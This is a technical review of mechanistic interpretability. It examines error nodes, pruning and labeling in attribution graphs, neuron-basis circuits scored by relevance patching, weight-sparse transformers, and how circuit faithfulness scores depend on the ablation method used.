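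An error node's share of the absolute input to a node understates its influence when features cancel. Suppose a node receives +50 from some features, −48 from others and +3 from an error node. The error supplies about 3% of the absolute input (3/101) but 60% of the net input (3/5). If the node is a feature that becomes active when its input exceeds 4, it would not be active without the error, so every path through it depends on an error node that appears negligible in the graph.

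Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. This does not solve the problem, because the errors' share would be 33% in the first example, where their net effect is zero, and about 6% in the second, where they supply most of the net input.

Cancellation also affects features and errors differently. An error node is a single vector containing everything the dictionary missed at one layer and token, so any opposing parts within it cancel before the absolute value is taken. Features are separate nodes, so the absolute value of each one's contribution is added in full. Suppose 55 features contribute +1 each, 45 contribute −1 each, and one error node contributes +10. The features and the error both have a net contribution of 10, but the error's share of the total absolute contribution is 10/110, or 9%.

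A dictionary with more active features can therefore score higher without explaining more of the net input. This might partly explain why JumpReLU did well despite its poor reconstruction, though no one has tested that. Researchers could check for both kinds of cancellation by reporting the signed contribution of error nodes to the output and to the most influential features. This needs no new experiment, because the original edge weights already have signs.

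## How much influence is left to features that nobody has labeled?

The graph replacement and completeness scores count every feature as explained, whether or not anyone knows what it represents. The explanation that people read is much smaller than the full graph. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers first prune the least influential nodes and edges. They then inspect the remaining features, combine those with similar roles into groups called supernodes, and give each group a name such as "Texas" or "say a capital". They leave many features out of these groups. To measure how much these omissions matter, researchers can recalculate both scores, counting every omitted feature as an error node.

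### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune in two steps:

- They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones, which together hold about 80% of the total influence.
- They score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence on the output. They keep the top edges, which together hold about 98% of the total score.

They chose both thresholds by hand. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

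The 80% is a share of the sum of all the nodes' influences, which counts each path once for every node on it. In the earlier worked graph, that sum is 2.32 rather than 1, so keeping 80% of it is not the same as explaining 80% of the output.

Ameisen and colleagues give the actual trade-off for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores:

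| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27 most influential nodes give a completeness of 0.58. The next 28 add 0.12, the next 82 add 0.13, and the last 99 add only 0.04. A small graph therefore captures a good deal, but each further improvement requires interpreting many more nodes.

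A graph's replacement score can't be higher than its completeness score, because every path has at least one edge. The default graph for this prompt therefore traces at most 70% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, even if someone correctly labels all 55 nodes.

### Counting an unlabeled feature as an error

The worked graph shows the effect of leaving one feature unlabeled. The output gets 0.6 of its input from F2 and 0.3 from F1. F2 gets 0.7 of its input from F1, and F1 gets 0.8 of its input from the token. Error nodes supply the rest of each node's input.

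Suppose nobody can tell what F2 represents, so it counts as an error:

- The only path that still connects the token to the output runs through F1 alone. The replacement score is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, down from 0.58.
- The output now gets only 0.3 of its input from an explained source.
- F1's weight in the completeness score falls from 0.72 to 0.3, because its path through F2 no longer counts. The completeness score is (1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.3) = 0.54/1.3 ≈ 0.42, down from 0.82.

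F2 has an influence of 0.6, but removing its label lowers the replacement score by only 0.336. The other 0.264 of its influence starts at error nodes, so it was already unexplained when F2 had a label.

If F1 is the unlabeled feature instead, the replacement score falls to 0, because every path from the token runs through F1. Completeness is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0) / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.38. One missing label can therefore leave no fully labeled path from prompt to output, so the number of labeled features is a poor guide to how much they explain.

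### Why hand-drawn graphs have no scores

The diagrams in papers are usually even smaller than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their diagrams, which often leave out parts of the graph that are necessary but "boring". In an addition problem, for example, some features only represent that the text is a math problem. The model may need them to produce a number at all, but they don't help explain why it answers 95 rather than 96.

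This is a fair reason for leaving such features out of a diagram, but a weaker one for not reporting a score. Without a score, readers can't tell whether the omitted features carry 10% of the influence or 70%, or whether all of them are boring. Ameisen and colleagues left it to future work to measure how much information such diagrams lose. They suggest comparing prompts of the same kind and setting aside the features present in all of them.

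### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, scored one human-labeled subgraph and compared it with the result of their automated method. They used Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five short sentences about the concepts involved, called probe prompts. Two of them are "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo measure each feature's activation on these sentences and apply fixed rules in order:

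1. If the feature peaks on the same single token in at least 80% of the sentences, it is a detector for that token, and they name it after the token, such as "Texas".
2. If it is in layer 7 or later and peaks on function words such as "is" and "the", they name it after the nearby content word that it seems to promote, such as "Say (Austin)".
3. If its activity is spread over much of the sentence, they treat it as representing a relationship, such as "(capital) related".
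4. Most other features count as detectors for a broader concept. Their names come from the content word on which they are most active.

Features with the same role and name form a group. Comparing several sentences can prevent a feature from being misnamed. One feature seemed to detect the word "is" in the original prompt, but in the other sentences it was active on various function words just before "capital", so the method named it "Say (capital)".

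The Dallas graph has 1,182 features after an initial selection by influence. The scores for its labeled part are:

| Labels from | Labeled features | Groups | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Human annotator | 21 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An earlier version of the study gave 0.53 and 0.83 as averages, but the current paper gives them for this prompt alone. The human annotator reached a completeness of 0.70 with very few features, but a replacement score of 0.30 means that 70% of the influence on the output started at an error node or passed through an unlabeled feature.

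Separating these two causes requires the score of the whole graph, which the earlier version of the study reports for five short prompts. On average, the replacement score was 0.70 for the whole graph and 0.54 for the labeled part. About 30% of the influence therefore started at error nodes, and another 16% came from the prompt but passed through at least one unlabeled feature. The completeness score fell less, from 0.90 for the whole graph to 0.83 for the labeled part.

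The whole graph for the Dallas prompt had a replacement score of 0.72 in that version. If this also holds for the graph that the human annotator labeled, about 42% of the influence ran from the prompt to the output through at least one unlabeled feature, compared with 28% that started at error nodes. These figures are the closest to a direct measurement of the influence that passes through unlabeled features, but they cover only a few simple prompts on a small model.

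Birardi and Paulo also list average scores of 0.69 and 0.89 over 82 graphs, which they describe as scores for labeled features. These averages are almost identical to the earlier ones for whole graphs, so they may be whole-graph scores as well.

### Features that similar prompts share

Birardi and Paulo's results also give an idea of how much influence the "boring" features have. They compare the graphs for two prompts of the same kind and use the term scaffold for the features that appear in both under the same group name. Scaffold influence is these features' share of a graph's total influence.

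For the prompts about Dallas and Oakland, the scaffold consists of 119 features that carry about half of the influence in each graph. Features that are in both graphs but change groups, typically from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", carry another 12–14%. Features that appear in only one graph carry about 20%.

Scaffold influence averaged 53% for questions about state capitals, 42% for company founders, 36% for painters and 25% for book authors. For state capitals, it was 75% in the early layers and 16% in the late ones, so the features that distinguish one answer from another are mostly near the output.

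A diagram that omitted everything the Dallas and Oakland prompts share would therefore lose about half of the influence. This probably overestimates how much of the influence is uninteresting, because the shared part can include groups such as "capital" that a good diagram would keep.

### The scores ignore whether the labels are right

A feature counts as explained if it belongs to a group, whatever the group's name. Swapping the names "Dallas" and "Texas" would change neither score, so testing the names requires an intervention.

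Birardi and Paulo used them to change the model's answers. For a prompt about a city in California, they suppressed the features labeled with Californian concepts, strengthened the ones labeled with the matching Texan concepts, and checked whether the answer changed from Sacramento to Austin. They did this for all 49 states other than Texas, with several choices of which Texan features to strengthen:

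| Texan features strengthened | States for which the answer became Austin |
|---|---|
| Groups from probe prompting | 40 |
| Human-labeled groups | 38 |
| The 100 most influential features, without labels | 6 |
| Human-labeled groups with the names shuffled | 0 |

The human-labeled groups worked for 38 states and the shuffled groups worked for none, although both contain the same features and so would have the same replacement and completeness scores.

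The comparison with the 100 most influential features is less fair. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital for the named groups and counted a success if any of them worked, but they tried the unlabeled features only as a single set. They also tried all seven combinations for the shuffled groups, and none ever worked, which is better evidence that the names matter.

The method's success rate also depends on tuning. With the best combination of concepts and the best strength for each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the answer changed as intended in 73% of cases. With all three concepts at one fixed strength, it changed as intended in 31%.

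### Labels that are coarser than the features

A label can be useful for an intervention even if it describes the feature imprecisely. Ameisen and colleagues say their interpretations are typically "much too coarse" to account for exactly when a feature is active, and they regard this coarseness as another major source of error. The graph has nodes for reconstruction error but none for this error.

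One test used twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature that meant "say 'during'" should be active on all twelve, but no feature was. Each feature that seemed to have this meaning was active on only some of the prompts, so it must represent something more specific.

A label may also apply only within one graph. Ameisen and colleagues put a feature into their "Michael Jordan" group although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The label is reasonable for a prompt about Michael Jordan but would be misleading elsewhere.

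Addition is a rare case in which researchers can check a label completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activate each feature. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given the same features based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had labeled a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5.

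A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is easy to mislabel as a feature for sums ending in 5, because all such sums end in 5. But at most 200 of the 10,000 problems add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, while 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, so the wrong label is at least five times too broad. It also puts the feature at the wrong step of the calculation, since the model uses the digits 6 and 9 to work out the final 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse in areas such as refusals, where there is no complete list of cases to check.

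### Automatic labels

Annotating one graph by hand can take one or two hours, so several groups have automated the work. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but newer results show a smaller gap.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes groups of nodes by what they do in the circuit. Its nodes are MLP neurons, but the method would also work with features. For each neuron, it calculates how much every input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. It groups two neurons only if both profiles are similar, which it measures with the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have a harmonic mean of 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5.

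This grouping separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposing effects, compared with 14–20% for three standard clustering methods.

One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's profiles from a description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had chosen in the circuit for the Dallas question:

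| Profile described | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Next tokens that the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The language model had the advantage of 20 attempts per group, with only the best counted. Even a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation unpredicted (1 − 0.81² ≈ 0.34).

Arora and colleagues also ran the whole method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and switched off one group at a time. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Switching off the group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas". Both effects fit the labels. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect, and not every label predicted the result. One group was described as suppressing direct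 answers about capitals, but switching it off made "Austin" slightly less likely. In a separate case study, Arora and colleagues found groups that strongly affected whether a jailbreak succeeded.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model describes each feature from example texts, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. On 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B, it placed an average of 208 features in groups, compared with 34 for human annotators.

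To compare the quality of the groups, Patel and colleagues gave a language model a description of a group and asked it to pick which of ten features belonged to that group. It was right 93% of the time for the automatic groups, 67% for the human ones and 22% for random ones. This test favors the automatic groups because it uses the same kind of feature descriptions that the method sorts. When the task was to recognize texts that activate the group, the scores were almost equal, at 83% and 82%.

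In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method also found a group for the intermediate state or country, such as Texas in the Dallas question. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and strengthening them raised it. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps of the calculation. Automation therefore saves time but has not solved the problem that Ameisen and colleagues found in their own labels.

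The number of grouped features also doesn't measure their influence. The pruned graphs had roughly 585 features each, so the language model left about two thirds of them ungrouped and the human annotators about 94%. Some of this is deliberate, because Patel and colleagues instruct the model to leave out most grammar and punctuation features, much as people leave boring features out of a diagram. Influence is usually concentrated in a minority of nodes, so the ungrouped features probably carry a smaller share of the influence than of the count. But nobody has measured that share for these 15 graphs, or for the hand-drawn graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

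## Do circuits built from neurons do better, since they have no error terms?

Error nodes exist because a trained dictionary only approximates the model. Neurons are the model's own units, so a circuit built from them needs no dictionary and has no error nodes. Results from 2026 cast doubt on the usual objection that neuron circuits have to be far larger than feature circuits, but they also show that much of a neuron circuit can remain undescribed.

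### An exact sum

Apart from a constant that some models add, the output of an MLP sublayer is

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its column of the second matrix, called the down-projection. Each neuron thus adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The formula resembles the one for an SAE, but the two sides are equal, so there is no ε.

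Suppose an MLP has three neurons with activations 2.0, 0.5 and −0.1 and output vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1). Its output is (1.7, 0.9). A circuit with only the first two neurons gives (2.0, 1.0), and the missing part, (−0.3, −0.1), is exactly the third neuron's contribution. Leaving out neurons therefore also creates a remainder, but its parts are known. Researchers can study an unexplained neuron on other inputs because it always writes along the same vector, whereas an error node can point in a different direction on every prompt.

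The sum covers only the MLPs. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and a circuit of MLP neurons doesn't break the heads' outputs into smaller parts.

### Which numbers count as neurons?

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 458,752 MLP neurons. They used the four agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. For each task, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The features came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with eight times as many features as input dimensions. The circuit could include an SAE's error term as a single node if the term's score exceeded the threshold, which favors the SAEs.

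The first change was to use the neurons' activations before the down-projection. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the down-projection has already mixed all the neurons together. At similar scores, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

The formula suggests why. If a neuron is active on plural nouns, its effect is a single number before the down-projection. Afterward, the effect is spread over every coordinate where the neuron's output vector isn't zero, and a circuit has to keep many of those coordinates to preserve it. Arora and colleagues also hypothesize that the MLP encourages training to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons because it applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but not to the output coordinates.

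### Scoring neurons by relevance patching

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. The second change was to score nodes by relevance patching (RelP), the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues that Arora and colleagues developed at the same time and were the first to apply to individual neurons. The score of a node v is

RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

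where x is the original sentence, x′ is its partner with the opposite grammatical number, and m is the task metric. Attribution patching multiplies the same two kinds of quantity. The difference is that RelP calculates the gradient in a linearized copy of the model, which treats some quantities as constants:

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the denominator constant |
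| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| SiLU, the nonlinear function x·σ(x) | Hold σ(x) constant |
| Multiplication of two branches in the MLP | Halve the gradient |

An ordinary gradient can be misleading for normalization, which divides a vector by a measure of the vector's size. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the vector times its gradient is zero. This suggests that the vector has no effect, even though it completely determines the result. Holding the denominator constant attributes the whole result to the vector.

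The half rule, in the last row of the table, halves two gradients in each MLP neuron to avoid double counting. In models such as Llama, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, g and u. With the nonlinear factor s held constant, its activation is s × g × u. If s = 0.5, g = 3 and u = 4, the activation is 6. The gradient for g is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for u is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so its score is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the activation. Halving both gradients reduces each score to 3, so the total is 6. Without this rule, the score would double at every MLP along a path, so a path through five MLPs would get 32 times its proper score.

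RelP needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. It can also be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the exact effects of patching on 100 pairs of prompts for identifying indirect objects. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

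However, the advantage depends on what the circuit's nodes are. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to connections between attention heads and whole MLPs in Llama 3.1, using the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. RelP and attribution patching both had an average CMD of 0.08, and integrated gradients had 0.10.

### About 200 neurons

With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and complement scores, averaged over the four agreement tasks and counting a neuron once for each token where it appears in the circuit. This is about as sparse as the circuits of MLP features. RelP's approximations can't inflate the scores directly, because RelP only selects the nodes and the tests run on the original model.

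The earlier figures of 1,500 neurons for Pythia-70M and 50,000 for Gemma-2-2B are therefore poor evidence that neuron circuits have to be large, because they depend on a particular choice of coordinates and scoring method. On Gemma-2-2B, Arora and colleagues again found that circuits built from activations needed about a hundredth as many nodes as circuits built from MLP outputs. Dividing 50,000 by 100 gives 500, about the size of the feature circuits for that model. This estimate is rough, since the 50,000 neurons explained half of the performance and the 500 feature-circuit nodes explained most of it. The factor of 100 may also not apply to a model as small as Pythia-70M.

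The 200 neurons don't fully explain subject-verb agreement, because the test never ablates attention. The attention heads keep running on whatever input they receive, and they still have to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb. Marks and colleagues included features of the attention outputs and the residual stream in their circuits, so their graphs had to account for more of the model. The faithfulness formula subtracts a baseline for what attention can do with every neuron set to its average, but a circuit's score still includes what neurons and attention achieve together.

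### The dispute over the baseline

Ameisen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about neurons in 2025. They compared transcoders with MLPs that kept only the neurons above an activation threshold. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately and better preserved the model's predictions.

Arora and colleagues object that a minimal comparison would run the same gradient-based tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features. The objection matters because an activation threshold selects neurons by how active they are, not by how much they affect the output. It also removes many weak contributions that may add up. If 50 strong neurons each contribute 1.0 to a logit and 10,000 weak ones each contribute 0.01, a threshold that keeps only the strong neurons loses two thirds of the total.

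In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced the disadvantage of neurons on Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, the unexplained variance was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. They then trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The corrected version preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was still much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. But the corrected version has a trained component and no longer reproduces the MLP exactly, which removes part of the appeal of using neurons.

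Attribution graphs give a mixed result too. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 30 prompts to compare graphs of only the most active neurons with transcoder graphs that had the same number of active units. At 10 to 100 active units, the public Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not.

Transcoders also have an advantage for narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text on which each was most active. The transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

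Feature circuits and neuron circuits overlap, because many transcoder features read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in the last third of the layers, these features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders they tested. These features were also more stable across training runs. In most configurations, over half of the features that appeared in two separate runs matched a neuron. A feature graph therefore already explains part of the model's behavior in terms of neurons.

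### From 257 neurons to 23

A neuron circuit has no error nodes, but people still have to work out what its neurons do. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. They excluded 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits, then kept each neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. From the 257 neurons left, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

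The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found with a CLT in a different model, which is good evidence that neurons can reveal the same intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues also multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the most likely answer for every group except "state", and the changes fit the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

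These interventions show that the chosen neurons matter, but not how much of the answer depends on the other 234, which make up 91% of the circuit. Adding up the neurons' scores doesn't give that share, because a path through several neurons counts once for each of them. With a threshold of 0.5% per neuron, the 257 scores total at least 128.5%. Measuring the share of the undescribed neurons would require something like the adjusted replacement score, which treats every unlabeled node as an error.

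The choice of neurons may also not be unique. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in an exhaustive test of subsets of neuron groups, more than one group could be sufficient for the same behavior.

The automatic descriptions don't always reveal a neuron's role. At the subject of sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron was in layer 19, and the automatic description of its negative activations was "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues read its strongest examples themselves and found that these activations occur on plural subjects in English, which is what the task requires. Someone who relied on the automatic description would have counted this neuron as unexplained.

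The connections between neurons make a circuit harder to interpret. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the agreement tasks, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### What late-2026 work says about the remainder

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers who use learned dictionaries study an approximation of the network and usually ignore the network itself. If neurons are already understandable, researchers don't need the approximation or its error terms. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

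The 2–4% is a share of poles, so it can't be compared directly with the share of influence that starts at error nodes. A few poorly understood neurons could carry much of the influence on a particular answer. Cammarata also warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

Shone and Dunlap suggest labeling confusing neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These prompts have little in common, and the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent related concepts. A readable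 circuit for a fact may therefore still be large.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), more directly measures what descriptions miss. They gave a language model the description of a neuron and asked it to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of a text. For strong activations, replacing the ablated neuron with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage, and the other 27% is a measure of how imprecise the descriptions are.

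Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. In a LessWrong response, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

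This is consistent with the result of 200 neurons for agreement because the two tests measure different things. The agreement test measures only the choice between two verb forms and sets the other neurons to their averages, which preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. inneratom-ai sets the other neurons to zero and requires good predictions on ordinary text, so the remaining neurons have to supply everything the MLPs contribute. Neurons can give small circuits for narrow tasks, but an almost complete account of a large model's MLPs would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons on every token.

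### Training models to have small circuits

Another way to avoid error terms is to train a model whose own parts form small circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had few connections. On their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they wanted by including more edges, since no dictionary limits its accuracy, but larger circuits are harder to read.

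*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70M.

In a different model built for interpretability research, redundancy can persist even when circuits are small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average faithfulness of 1.01 for circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts written like simple children's stories. Removing the circuit reduced the probability of the expected word to a median of 12% of its original value. For 5 of the 16 prompts, however, more than 20% of the original probability remained, and for some a large share did. This indicates that other neurons supported the same word.

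The main limitation of weight-sparse models is that the models people use are dense. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. They connected the two with linear maps, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's, and trained the bridges so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers would still predict text well. If a bridge fails to convert part of a dense activation, the sparse circuit can't explain that part, so the explanation of the dense model again has a reconstruction error.

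## How much do the scores depend on the way they are measured?

A circuit's score depends on the test as well as on the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had ablated their models in the same way. They then rescored published circuits under different procedures. Their main example was Wang and colleagues' circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small. It originally scored 87% of the intact model's logit difference, but under another reasonable procedure its median score was well over 100%.

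### Zero, mean or a value from another prompt

Mean ablation and patching preserve the part of a node's activation that is the same across prompts, while zero ablation removes it, so the methods can give completely different results for a node with a large constant activation.

Suppose a node D has the activation

D = max(0, s + k − 10)

Here s comes from a node S, which has the value 4 on the test prompts and 0 on corrupted versions that lack the relevant information. The other input, k, comes from a node K, which has the value 10 on all of these prompts, perhaps because it represents that a verb comes next. If the task metric m is simply the value of D, the intact model scores 4 + 10 − 10 = 4, and the fully ablated model scores 0 under all three methods. A circuit that contains S and D but leaves out K gets these scores:

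| Replacement for K's activation | k | m(C) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over the corrupted prompts | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Value on the paired corrupted prompt | 10 | 4 | 1 |

K looks essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under the other two. Niels and Iván describe the same effect for any part of a model that is constant on the task. Both results are valid, because K is necessary for producing a verb at all but doesn't help to choose between verb forms. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the indirect object circuit to include the mechanism that causes the model to output a name, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model selects the name.

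Miller and colleagues confirmed the point in a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. One edge carries only the position of each character, which doesn't vary between inputs. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit in 2023 because the model fails when the edge is set to zero. But the three search algorithms they were testing relied on patching, which leaves the edge's information intact, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by patching and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

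Mean ablation and patching can also give different results. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. With every node set to its mean activation, the model was right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. With activations patched in from an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the patched activations carry information about the wrong sport.

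Subtracting the fully ablated model's score can remove this kind of difference. In the running example, the intact model scores 4.0. With mean ablation, the circuit scores 3.3 and the fully ablated model 0.5. Suppose that effects add up and that each node's mean lies halfway between its values for singular and plural subjects. Patching from a sentence with the opposite number then moves every node twice as far as mean ablation does, so the circuit scores 2.6 and the fully ablated model −3.0. Dividing the circuit's score by the intact model's gives 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.65 for patching. Marks and colleagues' formula gives 0.8 for both; for patching, the calculation is (2.6 + 3.0)/(4.0 + 3.0) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the fully ablated model's score, which may account for some of the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found in their circuit.

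Later studies still found large differences:

- *Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for circuits by patching and then scored them with mean ablation. On completing Python documentation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Sensitivity seemed to grow with the number of ablated edges.
- *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of attention-head circuits varied more under zero ablation. For several languages, a comparison set of heads was more faithful than the circuit, even though removing it did much less damage. One possible reason is that zero ablation had also switched off heads that interfere with the answer.
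- *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that good scores were much easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were less complete. This is probably because paired prompts share a lot, and patching preserves everything they share.

Patching gave the indirect object circuit lower scores than mean ablation did, so it isn't always the easier test. Some results don't depend on the method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add 1 to every sum. When the heads responsible were ablated, the models went back to ordinary addition on 100% of problems, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the problem.

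### The prompts behind the mean

The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Over ordinary text, where the next word usually isn't a verb, K might average 1 instead of 10. D would then be max(0, 4 + 1 − 10) = 0, and mean ablation would give the same result as zero ablation. If the mean were taken only over sentences with singular subjects, the ablated nodes would still carry the information that the subject is singular.

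The scores also depend on the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as they added more, probably because an average over few prompts still contains traces of particular names. If the prompts are independent, the random deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so averaging over seven prompts leaves about 38% of a single prompt's deviation and averaging over 100 leaves 10%.

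The test prompts also affect the score. The indirect object circuit was consistently more faithful on sentences that mention the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John …") than on those that mention the recipient first.

### Nodes, edges and positions

A circuit diagram shows nodes and edges, but many tests ablate only nodes. These tests keep every connection between the circuit's nodes, including those the circuit leaves out. Edge-level tests ablate the omitted connections too. For the indirect object circuit, edge-level ablation gave substantially higher scores, which suggests that the omitted connections, on balance, pushed the model away from the correct name.

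The extra connections can also help. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from an earlier sequence. They extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequencies and identified the edges shared across all frequencies. With only these edges, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they also kept every other outgoing edge of the same components, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99. The difference grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

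The gap is this wide because the shared edges form an incomplete circuit. The full circuits in the four larger models already had an edge-level accuracy of 0.88 to 0.96, so extra edges could add little. A node-level test is therefore most misleading when a circuit has the right components but lacks many of the connections between them.

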